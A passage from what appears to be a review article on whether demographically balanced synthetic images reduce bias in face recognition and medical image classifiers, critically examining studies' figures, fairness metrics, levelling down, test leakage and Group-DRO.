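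| Balanced SD3.5, Arc2Face variations | 24 | 78.2% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 78.9% | 1.45 |
| Balanced Flux, Arc2Face variations | 24 | 76.3% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 75.1% | 76.8% | 1.49 |

Korshunov and colleagues conclude that balanced generation can significantly reduce racial bias. The standard deviation of accuracy across groups fell from 3.03 with real photographs to 1.06 with the balanced set that used IP-Adapter. With 6,000 pairs per group, the standard error of each accuracy is only about half a percentage point, so the drop isn't noise.

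### Where the smaller gap came from

Training on the IP-Adapter set instead of real photographs lowered accuracy by 7.2 points for African faces, 9.6 for Asian faces, 9.7 for Indian faces and 12.9 for Caucasian faces. The gap between groups shrank because accuracy fell most for Caucasian faces, which had been recognized most accurately.

Whether the balanced set makes face recognition fairer depends on why the gap between groups mattered. The model trained on real photographs got 18.2% of African pairs and 9.9% of Caucasian pairs wrong, while the model trained on the balanced set got 25.4% and 22.8% wrong. If the harm lies in the difference between groups, for example because police stop one group more than another after bad matches, the balanced set removes most of it. But at a passport gate, Black and white travellers would both meet more errors than before. Philosophers call this *levelling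 down*, and many of them doubt that it improves anything. The balanced set gives a better standard deviation, but its worst-group accuracy is 74.6%, compared with 81.8% for real photographs.

The balanced set compares better with other synthetic sets. The reduced version of DCFace has 20 images per identity, close to the 24 in the balanced SD3.5 set with Arc2Face variations. Moving from DCFace to the balanced set raised average accuracy, with gains of 9.1 points for African faces and 1.2 for Asian faces, and losses of 1.9 for Caucasian faces and 1.3 for Indian faces. For a developer who can't use real photographs, this is a meaningful improvement for the group that was worst served.

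It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from balancing, because the two sets also differ in their generators. Digi2Real, a synthetic set made without balancing, had a standard deviation of 2.39, about the same as one of the balanced Flux sets (2.25). The models trained on SD3.5 did roughly as well on Indian faces as on African and Asian ones, even though the prompts never asked for Indian faces. That fits Alloula and colleagues' finding, from old patients' X-rays, that a model could do well on a group missing from its further training.

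Two groups can also have the same accuracy at a shared threshold but different rates of each kind of error. Suppose one group has false matches in 10% of its different-person pairs and false non-matches in 30% of its same-person pairs, and another group has the reverse. Both score 80%, but members of the second group are three times as likely to be mistaken for someone else.

Models trained on the balanced sets did much worse on a harder test, IJB-B, with a threshold that accepts one in 10,000 different-person pairs. The model trained on real WebFace photographs recognised 86.5% of same-person pairs. The SD3.5 model with 24 Arc2Face variations per identity recognised 19.6%, although it had the best combination of high average accuracy and small spread between groups of any synthetic set on the racial test. With 16 variations, the figure was 64.9%. A model trained on CASIA-WebFace, which is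 also real photographs, recognised only 13.6%. Korshunov and colleagues did not split these results by group, so the gaps at a strict threshold remain unknown.

### SynthFaces and the trouble with ratios

*SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer balanced set, made by balancing the embeddings before generating any images. A small generator, ID-Flow, learns from about 50,000 embeddings of real faces, each labeled by age, race and gender. It then produces new embeddings in equal numbers for whatever labels the researchers request, and Arc2Face turns each one into a face. This got closer to an even split than prompting did. On a scale where 0 is perfectly even, 1,000 faces from ID-Flow scored 0.037, compared with 0.101 for 1,000 faces from Flux.2 with balanced prompts and 0.891 for Flux.2 without them.

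Cleaning the data made it less balanced. The researchers removed pictures with visible defects, pictures that didn't match their labels, and faces that looked too much like others, which cut the number of identities from about 28,000 to 15,000. The imbalance in age rose from 0.0001 to 0.121. Lookalike faces were most common for combinations of labels that had been rare among the real embeddings, so those combinations ended up with fewer distinct synthetic people.

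For recognition, Karpukhin and colleagues trained a model on 500,000 images of about 10,000 balanced identities. They set the threshold to allow false matches in 0.1% of different-person pairs and calculated, for each racial group,

ratio = the group's false non-match rate ÷ the false non-match rate for everyone.

A ratio of 1 means that the group has a proportionate share of the misses. Across five standard tests, the highest ratio for any group averaged 1.097 for SynthFaces, compared with 1.280 for a model trained on the synthetic set HyperFace and 1.531 for one trained on Vec2Face. The paper describes the improvement over Vec2Face as 40%, but the ratio is 28% lower.

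The SynthFaces model was also far less accurate, averaging 76.4% on the five tests, against 88.4% for HyperFace and 93.5% for Vec2Face. Low accuracy by itself pushes this ratio towards 1. If a model misses 90% of all same-person pairs, no group's ratio can exceed 1.11 (1 ÷ 0.9), because no group can miss more than 100%. The results for the individual tests fit this explanation well.

| Test | SynthFaces accuracy | Highest ratio for any racial group |
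|---|---|---|
| LFW (ordinary pairs) | 91.3% | 1.197 |
| CALFW (age differences) | 79.1% | 1.170 |
| CFP-FP (front against profile) | 72.7% | 1.062 |
| AgeDB-30 (30-year age gaps) | 71.3% | 1.054 |
| CPLFW (different poses) | 67.9% | 1.003 |

The model looked fairer when it was less accurate. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy partly to the model being at an earlier stage of training, so a fully trained version could show whether it stays as fair at higher accuracy. They also compared it only with models trained on other synthetic datasets, which used different networks or amounts of data.

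In their other experiment, training on SynthFaces both raised accuracy and narrowed the gaps between groups. They trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on multiple-choice questions about the gender, race and age of the people in SynthFaces. To measure unfairness, they compared accuracy on one attribute, such as age, across groups of another, such as race. They averaged the difference between the best and worst groups over all six pairings. On close-up faces, training raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 79.7% and cut the average gap from 17.6 to 13.8 points. Training on similar questions about Vec2Face images lowered accuracy to 55.9% and widened the gap to 26.3 points. But they tested each model on the kind of synthetic images it had trained on, so the gains may not carry over to photographs of real people.

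Karpukhin and colleagues warn that their dataset is balanced only in its labels. Arc2Face and Flux, which generate the images, carry biases from their own training data, and combinations of attributes that were rare in that data may produce less realistic or less varied images.

A balanced synthetic set can also raise accuracy for every group and narrow the gaps between them, at least with enough images. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report results for VariFace, a synthetic set that balances identities by race and gender. On Racial Faces in the Wild, a model trained on VariFace beat one trained on CASIA-WebFace by 5.3 points for African faces, 5.5 for Asian, 4.2 for Indian and 1.7 for Caucasian. The standard deviation across groups, calculated from their figures, fell from 2.9 to 1.5. However, they don't give the size of the training sets, and the largest version of VariFace has six million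 images, about twelve times as many as CASIA-WebFace, so some of the gain may come from size. VariFace is also not public. A model trained on four million real photographs still did better than the VariFace model for every group.

### Mixing real and synthetic faces

Korshunov and colleagues propose combining their SD3.5 images with real photographs, which they expect to raise accuracy while keeping the gaps small, but they didn't test this. Atzori and colleagues had already tried a similar mixture with older generators.

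The researchers started with 5,000 real identities from BUPT-Balancedface, which has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian people. They added 5,000 synthetic identities in the same proportions, from one of three generators. The existing synthetic sets held too few faces of some groups, so the researchers generated more, using a classifier to steer the generator towards the underrepresented groups. For DCFace, about 1,000 of the 1,250 African identities were new.

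Balancing alone did not equalise accuracy. A model trained only on 5,000 balanced DCFace identities scored 70.0% on African faces and 82.2% on Caucasian ones. The standard deviation of its accuracy across groups was 4.45, compared with 2.83 for the model trained on balanced real identities. Since both training sets had 5,000 balanced identities, the difference probably comes from the images, which is the problem Karpukhin and colleagues warn about.

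The mixtures did better:

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real identities | 68.1% | 71.7% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 2.83 |
| The same, plus 5,000 from GAN-Control | 73.1% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 77.5% | 2.41 |
| The same, plus 5,000 from DCFace | 78.6% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 3.06 |
| The same, plus 5,000 from IDiff-Face | 79.5% | 82.0% | 85.8% | 83.8% | 2.33 |
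| 10,000 real identities, balanced | 72.7% | 75.9% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 2.72 |
| CASIA-WebFace (real, unbalanced) | 87.5% | 86.3% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 2.91 |

Adding synthetic identities to the 5,000 real ones raised accuracy for every group, by between 3 and 11 points. The same happened when the researchers repeated the runs with *data augmentation*, which randomly distorts the training images. The effect on the gaps between groups was smaller and less consistent. The standard deviation fell in five of the six mixtures compared with the 5,000 real identities alone, but in only three compared with 10,000 balanced real identities. Atzori and colleagues write in their abstract that fairness almost always stayed the same or worsened, but in their conclusion that a mixture can produce a fairer model.

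One of those three improvements was a small case of levelling down. Compared with the model trained on 10,000 real identities, the mixture with GAN-Control was more accurate for three groups, by less than half a point each. Its standard deviation fell mainly because accuracy on Indian faces dropped by 1.7 points.

The error ratios that Atzori and colleagues report match the best group's accuracy divided by the worst group's, although their formula calls for error rates. Recalculated from error rates, the ratio rises from 1.30 for the 5,000 real identities to 1.45 for the mixture with IDiff-Face, even though the mixture lowered every group's error rate by at least 9 percentage points and had the smallest standard deviation in the table. The ratio rose because errors fell by a larger fraction for Caucasian faces, which already had the fewest.

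It is unclear how much of the gain would remain with better real data. With 10,000 identities, the models trained on BUPT-Balancedface averaged 83.4% on six standard tests, while a model trained on CASIA-WebFace averaged 95.4%. Synthetic images may have helped so much because the network learned so little from the real ones. CASIA-WebFace, though unbalanced, also produced a more accurate model than any of the mixtures for every group, including African faces, which make up less than a tenth of the collection by one published count.

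## Medical image classifiers trained with synthetic images

Researchers often propose synthetic images in medicine because real medical images are scarcer than the millions of web photographs available for face recognition, and because they include very few patients from some groups. Collecting more real images also means paying experts to label each one.

Medical image datasets can contain far fewer images of some groups than of others. In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026) examined 17,728 images from ISIC, a widely used collection of skin lesion photographs, and placed only 7.9% in the two darkest of six skin types. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) used 66,760 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, 68% of them from white patients and 3.7% from Asian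 patients. Some diseases also look different from one group to another. Psoriasis often looks greyish or violet on darker skin and salmon pink on lighter skin (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *FairGen*). A generator has to learn the rarer appearance from the same images that were too few for the classifier.

Most of the generators in this section are text-prompted versions of Stable Diffusion that researchers fine-tuned on medical images, so they may have skews from both the web and the hospital archive. An earlier generator by researchers at Google takes labels, such as a disease and a sex, instead of text prompts. All of these generators learned from real images, unlike the ones that trained on their own output and produced more and more images of men.

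### Equal numbers of each group, the usual share of each disease

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested the label-based design on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Ktena and colleagues first posted the work in April 2023, so its generators are old, but later studies still build on its sampling rule. The rule picks a disease as often as it occurs in the real data and then picks a group at random, with equal chances:

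P(disease, group) = P(disease) × (1 ÷ number of groups).

If 10% of the patients in a real collection have an enlarged heart and 70% of those are men, then 10% of the patients in the synthetic images also have an enlarged heart, but half of those are men. Keeping each disease's share the same stops the classifier from predicting rare diseases too often. Evening out the groups removes the association skew, so sex is no longer a clue to the disease. But a classifier trained only on evenly sampled images would also not learn real associations, such as melanoma being more common in white patients than in Black patients.

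For the chest X-rays, the researchers trained on 201,055 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection, 59% of which were of men. They tested on other CheXpert images and on 17,723 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On the NIH images, training with synthetic images raised the average AUROC by 5.2% and narrowed the gap between men and women by 44.6%. On the CheXpert images, it narrowed the gap between races by 31.7%. The NIH images have no race labels, so the researchers couldn't check whether that gain carried over to them. These improvements are relative, so a 10-point gap that narrows by 44.6% is still about 5.5 points.

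Sampling evenly across sex and race can't explain the X-ray results, because the generator in that comparison received only disease labels and the researchers couldn't choose the sex or race of its patients. The synthetic images may instead have improved the classifier in general. Ktena and colleagues' analysis of the skin classifiers suggests that synthetic images made them rely less on features that happened to occur with a disease in the training data.

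In the skin experiment, the researchers removed photographs until the training set held at most 100 of the rarer sex, then generated images with a specified disease and sex. Sensitivity (the true positive rate) for three dangerous skin cancers rose by 27.3% on photographs from the same American service. On Australian photographs it rose by 63.5%, and the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. Repeating the existing photographs of the rarer sex, which takes much less computation, narrowed the gap only slightly.

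The Australian test favoured the method in two ways, though. The sex that was rare in training was the majority in the Australian photographs, so a better result for that sex counted for more. Unlike the X-ray generator, this generator had also trained on unlabelled photographs from the test collection, so it had already seen images of this kind, even though the patients were new to the classifier.

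The measured benefit of synthetic images also depends on the comparison model. On tissue slides from a hospital left out of training, a classifier trained with synthetic images was 48.5% more accurate than a baseline trained without them, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real slides with randomly altered colours. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate their benefit.

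Ktena and colleagues warn that a poor or biased generator could make a classifier less fair. The generator may be unable to produce images of a certain disease in a certain group, may always show the same version of it, or may show it incorrectly. For the 2023 version, dermatologists assessed 488 synthetic skin images and found half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended disease in 56% of cases, about the same as for real photographs (54%).

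Testing at other hospitals is essential because a fairness gain at one hospital may not hold at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that classifiers use demographic traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Removing the shortcuts narrowed the fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the improvement did not carry over to data from elsewhere.

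### Chest X-rays with a chosen sex, age and race

Moroianu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on about 68,000 pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports from the Boston hospital to make RoentGen-v2. Each prompt specifies the synthetic patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's findings. For every report in the training set, the researchers wrote prompts for all eight combinations of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, with an age within five years of the real patient's. Since each finding appears with every sex and race, the synthetic set should have almost no association skew for those traits.

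Attribute classifiers then checked each image against its prompt. If the apparent sex, race or age didn't match, the program generated a replacement up to three times before dropping the prompt. It dropped 9.4% of the prompts, nearly always because the apparent race didn't match, and kept 565,154 images. Asian patients ended up with 97,903 images, compared with about 156,000 for each of the other groups. Because the filter keeps the X-rays in which a classifier can most easily recognise race, the synthetic racial groups may look more distinct than real ones.

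The researchers trained chest disease classifiers under four regimes: real-only, synthetic-only, mixed and pretraining. The table gives the average AUROC for three of them.

| Test images | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Boston hospital | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH (Maryland) | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
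| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pretraining on synthetic images raised the AUROC by 6.5% on average, compared with 2.7% for training on a mixture of real and synthetic images and 2.1% for training on synthetic images alone. A likely reason is that synthetic images outnumber real ones by more than eight to one in the mixture, so the classifier learns mostly from synthetic X-rays, whereas a pretrained classifier finishes training on real images only. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained network started from random weights, while the others started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs.

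To assess fairness, Moroianu and colleagues compared groups defined by two traits, such as Black women or men aged 40 to 60. They measured the difference in AUROC between the best and worst groups, and the *underdiagnosis gap*, which is the difference between the highest and lowest underdiagnosis rates among the groups. A patient is underdiagnosed when the X-ray shows an abnormality but the classifier outputs "no finding".

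| Test images | Groups | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, pretrained | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 26.0 points | 21.0 points |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| Boston | Sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 61.4 | 51.9 |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 43.4 | 34.6 |
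| NIH | Sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| PadChest | Sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 60.3 | 49.0 |

The underdiagnosis gap shrank in all six comparisons, by 19.3% on average. The margins of error overlap in four of the six, but six reductions of similar size are unlikely to be due to chance. Results for the AUROC gap were less consistent. It didn't change for sex and race at the Boston hospital and widened by 6.8% for sex and age in Spain.

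The AUROC rose for every group in every test except Asian women at the Boston hospital, whose result didn't change significantly. The improvement therefore didn't come from levelling down, as much of the improvement in face recognition did. Even so, most of the underdiagnosis gap remains, and the classifier's error rate still differs by about 50 points between age groups.

The experiment doesn't show that demographic balance caused the gains, because none of the four regimes used an unbalanced synthetic set. Pretraining on half a million X-rays might help every group whatever the mix of patients.

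### How many real images it takes

Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*, found that synthetic images help most when real ones are few. They generated 458,920 images and trained classifiers to tell nine skin diseases apart. With 16 or 32 real photographs per disease, adding ten synthetic images for each real one raised accuracy by up to 13.3 points. Adding more than ten gave no reliable further gain. With 228 real photographs per disease, the effect on accuracy was between −2.2 and +2.0 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

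In a separate test on benign and malignant lesions, the same researchers report gains of 6.9 points for the lightest skin types, 11.9 for the middle ones and 7.5 for the darkest. But only one comparison remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. The baseline classifiers were already most accurate on the darkest skin, so that group had no deficit to make up.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, found the opposite pattern with chest CT scans. The task was to tell slices (cross-sections of a scan) of COVID-19 patients from normal ones. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate slices for a given age, sex and diagnosis, and made 2,000 for each of 20 combinations (two sexes, five age bands, COVID-19 or normal), or 40,000 in all. They scored each classifier on ten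 groups defined by sex and age.

The score was the *Matthews correlation*, which compares the classifier's answers with the true ones:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "COVID-19" and "normal" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. When one answer is rare, the score can be low even if accuracy is high. For example, in a group with 95 COVID-19 slices and 5 normal ones, a classifier that gets 94 of the 95 and 1 of the 5 right has an accuracy of 95% but a Matthews correlation of 0.29. A low score for a small group can therefore come from a few errors.

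| Training data | Average of the ten groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic first, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Adding synthetic images to 40,000 real slices raised the worst group's score from 0.17 to 0.31. With only 500 real slices, the classifier trained on the mix did worse than the one trained on all the real data, and the average score passed that baseline only at about 20,000 real slices. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that synthetic images do harm when real ones are few, because at 80 to 1 they drown out the real ones.

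That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment, which included no classifier trained on 500 real slices alone. The experiment shows only that training on 500 real slices plus 40,000 synthetic ones didn't match training on 58,499 real ones. This is compatible with the result from Sagers and colleagues, who compared training on the same few real photographs with and without synthetic images, at a ratio of only 10 synthetic images to each real one.

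In the last row of the table, pretraining on the same 40,000 synthetic slices before training on 585 real ones gave a worst-group score of 0.52, the highest of the 22 combinations. Moroianu and colleagues also got their best results from pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested synthetic slices with the same demographic mix as the real training data, a comparison missing from the RoentGen-v2 study. Pretraining on these slices left the classifier below the real-data baseline, however many real slices followed. This is the best evidence in medicine that demographic balance itself matters. It also suggests that later training on real images doesn't undo a skew picked up in pretraining.

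The size of the effect may be overstated. An age classifier's output matched the prompt for only 33% to 37% of the generated images, where guessing would give 20%, so either the prompts controlled age poorly or the age classifier was inaccurate. More seriously, the generator had been trained on 62,829 other real slices, so a hospital with only 585 couldn't have built it. The description of the data also implies that the researchers later tested the classifiers on those 62,829 slices, in which case the synthetic images may carry information about the test patients. Such a leak can't explain why balanced slices beat unbalanced ones, since both came from the same generator, but it could inflate every score that involves synthetic images.

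Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether synthetic slices, used as test images, could reveal which groups a classifier serves badly. A synthetic test set ranked the groups in exactly the same order as a reference set of 71,037 real slices, which was the same size. The ranking from a smaller set of 16,761 real slices matched the reference only roughly (a rank correlation of 0.61). The synthetic estimates were closer to the reference for groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the smaller real set, and the real estimates were closer for larger groups. But the generator had trained on roughly 70% of the reference slices, which partly explains the agreement, so the same agreement shouldn't be expected when auditing a classifier on new patients.

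### Darker skin

Munia and Imran (2025), in *DermDiff*, tuned Stable Diffusion on a collection of skin photographs and generated 60,000 images, 10,000 for each combination of three skin tones and two diagnoses (benign or malignant). They tested classifiers on 656 real photographs. On the darkest skin, a classifier trained on the original photographs had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, and one trained with the synthetic images reached 0.58. The other two groups also improved, from 0.70 to 0.72 and from 0.71 to 0.78. The gap between the best and worst groups stayed at 0.20.

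Results on the other test sets were mixed. On skin lesion images from an atlas, the AUROC for the darkest skin rose from 0.61 to 0.68. On an ISIC test set, the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.61 for lighter skin and from 0.80 to 0.57 for brown skin.

FairGen (June 2026) starts from Stable Diffusion, trains it more often on rare combinations of group and disease, and then adjusts it towards images that physicians preferred. Li, Zhang and colleagues applied it to skin photographs (grouped by skin tone), chest X-rays (by sex) and brain MRI scans (by age). They added the generated images to real ones and report fairness gains of 95.9%, 80.0% and 35.2%, respectively. These figures match the average relative change across four measures. For skin, one measure tripled, which counts as a 203% gain, while the other three improved by 42% to 75%.

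Their comparison with unmodified training of Stable Diffusion is more informative. The table shows the demographic parity difference (here, the gap between groups in how often they receive a diagnosis) on the study's own scale, where lower is fairer.

| Images added to the real ones | Skin, by skin tone | Brain MRI, by age | Chest X-ray, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.22 | 2.68 | 1.61 |
| From Stable Diffusion, tuned in the ordinary way | 25.04 | 2.87 | 0.86 |
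| From FairGen | 4.51 | 1.66 | 0.21 |

Training with ordinary synthetic images produced a much wider skin-tone gap than training without synthetic images. Only 10.6% of the skin photographs showed dark skin, and the generator trained on them without correction seems to have passed this imbalance on to the classifier and amplified it. The X-rays, in which the two sexes were much more evenly represented, showed no such effect.

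FairGen's gains may not come only from its images, because the method also gives more weight to poorly served groups while the classifier trains. In a small clinical check, experts compared 20 pairs of real and generated images for each type of image. They judged that the generated image showed the disease better in 85% of the skin pairs, 55% of the X-ray pairs and 25% of the MRI pairs.

A weak test can make synthetic images seem to reduce bias, as in a February 2026 study by Shabu and colleagues. They adapted Stable Diffusion to the 1,407 ISIC images that they had identified as showing dark skin, generated 808 more, and trained a classifier to separate lesions of pigment cells (moles and melanomas) from other lesions. Accuracy was 85.5% for the first classifier, tested on real images, and 92.1% for the second, tested on a mixture of real and synthetic images, so the two scores aren't directly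 comparable. The researchers conclude in the abstract that such images can substantially reduce bias, but they report no results by skin tone, so the study can't show any change in bias. They list a test on real images only, and results for each skin tone, as future work.

Even the rise in accuracy is hard to interpret. Only 18% of the original images show pigment-cell lesions, so a program that labeled every image "other" would be right 82% of the time, and the first classifier hardly beat that. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the classifier's cutoff between the two labels, fell from 0.977 to 0.948. This suggests that the second classifier had a better cutoff, not that it was better at telling the lesions apart. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The generator was trained on all 1,407 dark-skin images before the researchers set some aside for testing, so its training data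 included the test images.

Those images may not show dark skin. The researchers estimated skin type from pixel colours, which oddly put 1,352 images in the darkest type and only 55 in the next darkest. When Munia and Imran tested the same kind of estimate on photographs with known skin tones, it was right for 89% of the lightest group and 18% of the darkest.

### A review of 160 studies

*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, October 2026) is a systematic review of 160 studies of synthetic medical images from January 2020 to September 2025. About three quarters of the studies used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Diffusion models have since overtaken these generators, so the medical evidence is mostly about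 older technology.

Adding synthetic images to real ones improved results modestly, with median gains of 4.3% in accuracy, 5.3% in the share of cases caught and 4.0% in AUROC. For segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a lesion, the median gain was only 1.2%. Replacing real images with synthetic ones generally made results worse, with a median loss of 10.2% for segmentation. These are overall figures and are not broken down by demographic group.

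Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) to be at low risk of bias. Bias here means flaws in a study's design that could distort its result, not unequal treatment of groups. Many studies reported incomplete statistics, and the methods varied too much to pool the results, so the review gives medians instead of a combined estimate. If the flawed studies tend to overstate the benefit of their methods, as the skin-cancer study probably did by using a mixed test set, the true gains are smaller than the medians.

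## Balanced synthetic images for classifiers that rely on gender

The chest X-ray classifiers did better when trained on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards than when trained on a mixture. Research on gender shortcuts may explain why. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a label and another feature that holds in the training data but not in general. Suppose engineers have 2,000 photographs of faces and want a classifier that recognises smiles.

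| | Smiling | Not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 900 | 100 |
| Men | 100 | 900 |

A classifier that ignored mouths and called every woman smiling and every man unsmiling would classify 90% of these photographs correctly. In a group where half of the men and half of the women smile, it would be right half the time and wrong about every smiling man. A real network would also learn something about mouths, but using gender would improve its accuracy on these photographs whenever the mouth is hard to read.

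### How filling the gaps can fail

Adding 800 synthetic images of smiling men and 800 of unsmiling women brings all four groups to 900 images, so gender alone no longer predicts smiling across the whole dataset. But gender still predicts smiling among the real images alone and among the synthetic images alone.

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Share smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real women | 900 | 100 | 90% |
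| Real men | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Synthetic women | 0 | 800 | 0% |
| Synthetic men | 800 | 0 | 100% |

A classifier that can tell real from synthetic images can now label 3,400 of the 3,600 pictures (94%) correctly without using the mouth. Gender alone was enough to label 90% of the original photographs correctly, so adding the synthetic images has made shortcuts slightly more accurate. Once in use, the classifier will receive only real photographs, and for those it can still rely on gender.

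It doesn't have to tell them apart perfectly. Suppose a man's picture has a texture that is r times as common among real images as among synthetic ones. Before the classifier considers his mouth, the training data give

odds that he is smiling = (100 × r + 800) to (900 × r).

If texture carries no information, r is 1 and the odds are even. If r is 10, the odds are 1 to 5. If the texture occurs only in real photographs, the odds are 1 to 9, the same as before balancing.

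Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no number of added synthetic images can remove this fault. Adding images doesn't change the real ones, so 90% of the real women and 10% of the real men still smile, and those two shares can't both equal the share for the whole set. Deleting real images works, but balancing the example that way would leave only 100 images per group and discard 80% of the data.

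Another common method adds a synthetic set that is balanced on its own, such as 400 images for each of the four groups. Gender doesn't predict smiling in the synthetic images, but it still does in the real ones, and in the combined set 28% of the men and 72% of the women smile.

The theorem is about datasets, so it doesn't show whether a network will use the shortcut. That depends on how easily the network can recognise synthetic images. Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier work showing that diffusion models leave detectable traces in their output.

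### Synthetic images first, photographs second

The method pretrains a classifier on synthetic images and then trains it on real photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates the synthetic images from prompts that name both the label and the group, with equal numbers for every combination. Because neither step mixes real and synthetic images, the classifier can't use an image's source as a cue. The photographs are still skewed, though, so the second step can bring back the classifier's reliance on gender.

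Qraitem and colleagues tested this on three datasets. In CelebA-HQ the label is smiling and the shortcut is gender. In UTK-Face the label is gender and the shortcut is age. SpuCo Animals has two kinds of dog and two kinds of bird, and the shortcut is the background. The researchers removed images of the rare groups until between 90% and 99.9% of each class fitted the pattern (95% to 99.9% for the animals). Every method got the same number of synthetic images, and every network was pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the levels of skew.

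| Training | CelebA-HQ | UTK-Face | SpuCo Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 54.2% | – | 30.6% |
| Mixed, synthetic images fill the gaps | 64.9% | 36.5% | 59.5% |
| Mixed, balanced synthetic set added | 60.1% | 40.2% | 48.9% |
| Balanced synthetic first, then real | 82.8% | 56.2% | 72.6% |

The CelebA-HQ column comes from a vision transformer and the other two from ResNet-50, an older type of network. Mixing helped, but pretraining beat the better mixture by 13 to 18 points. The groups' mean accuracy also rose, so this isn't levelling down.

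The real-or-synthetic shortcut could explain why mixing gave weaker results. Consistent with this, networks trained on the mixtures represented real and synthetic animals as two separate clusters, while the pretrained network placed them closer together. But a network can encode where an image came from without using it to choose a label. When the researchers trained on the real animals first and the synthetic ones second, the sources were just as separate, yet worst-group accuracy was 59.6%, no better than the best mixture. Some of the advantage over mixing must therefore come from finishing on real photographs.

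### How much of the gain comes from balance

Qraitem and colleagues also varied the synthetic images used for pretraining on CelebA-HQ, this time with ResNet-50. They made one set as skewed as the photographs and another from prompts that named the label but not the gender.

| Synthetic images used for pretraining | Worst group | Mean of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 81.2% |
| Skewed like the photographs | 69.6% | 84.4% |
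| Gender left out of the prompt | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Balanced by prompt | 82.3% | 88.6% |

Nearly half of the 23-point gain for the worst group came from pretraining on synthetic images with the same skew as the photographs, and the other 13 points came from balancing the images. Unbalanced pretraining didn't help in the CT experiment, but both studies found balanced images clearly better than skewed ones.

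The third row is the most relevant to inheritance. Leaving gender out of the prompt lowered accuracy on the worst group by about five points, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion's own gender imbalance. The difference is less than twice its margin of error, and they don't report how many men and women the model generated, so the result only suggests that a generator's default skew lowers a classifier's accuracy on that group. It also suggests that this loss is much smaller than the loss from deliberately copying a severe skew.

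Naming the gender in the prompt balances the images only by gender. Qraitem and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion may add other biases that the prompt doesn't control. For example, it might draw the smiling men older than the unsmiling ones, and only a test for hidden associations would reveal that.

### Group-DRO, the rival without synthetic images

Engineers can also change the training method and leave the pictures alone. Group-DRO is the method Sagawa and colleagues used on the celebrity photographs. The last three letters stand for "distributionally robust optimisation". Ordinary training minimises the average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, over all the pictures. In the smiling example, the 100 smiling men make up a twentieth of that average. Group-DRO instead minimises

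the largest value, over all groups, of the group's average loss.

The program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies the weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small constant, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. If smiling men have a loss of 3, every other group has a loss of 0.1 and η is 0.01, then after 100 steps the weight of the smiling men has grown 18 times as much as any other group's. The network can then lower its weighted loss most by classifying smiling men correctly.

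Group-DRO needs a group label for every training picture, and it can't supply new ones. If a group has only a few pictures, the network can memorise them without learning anything that applies to other people.

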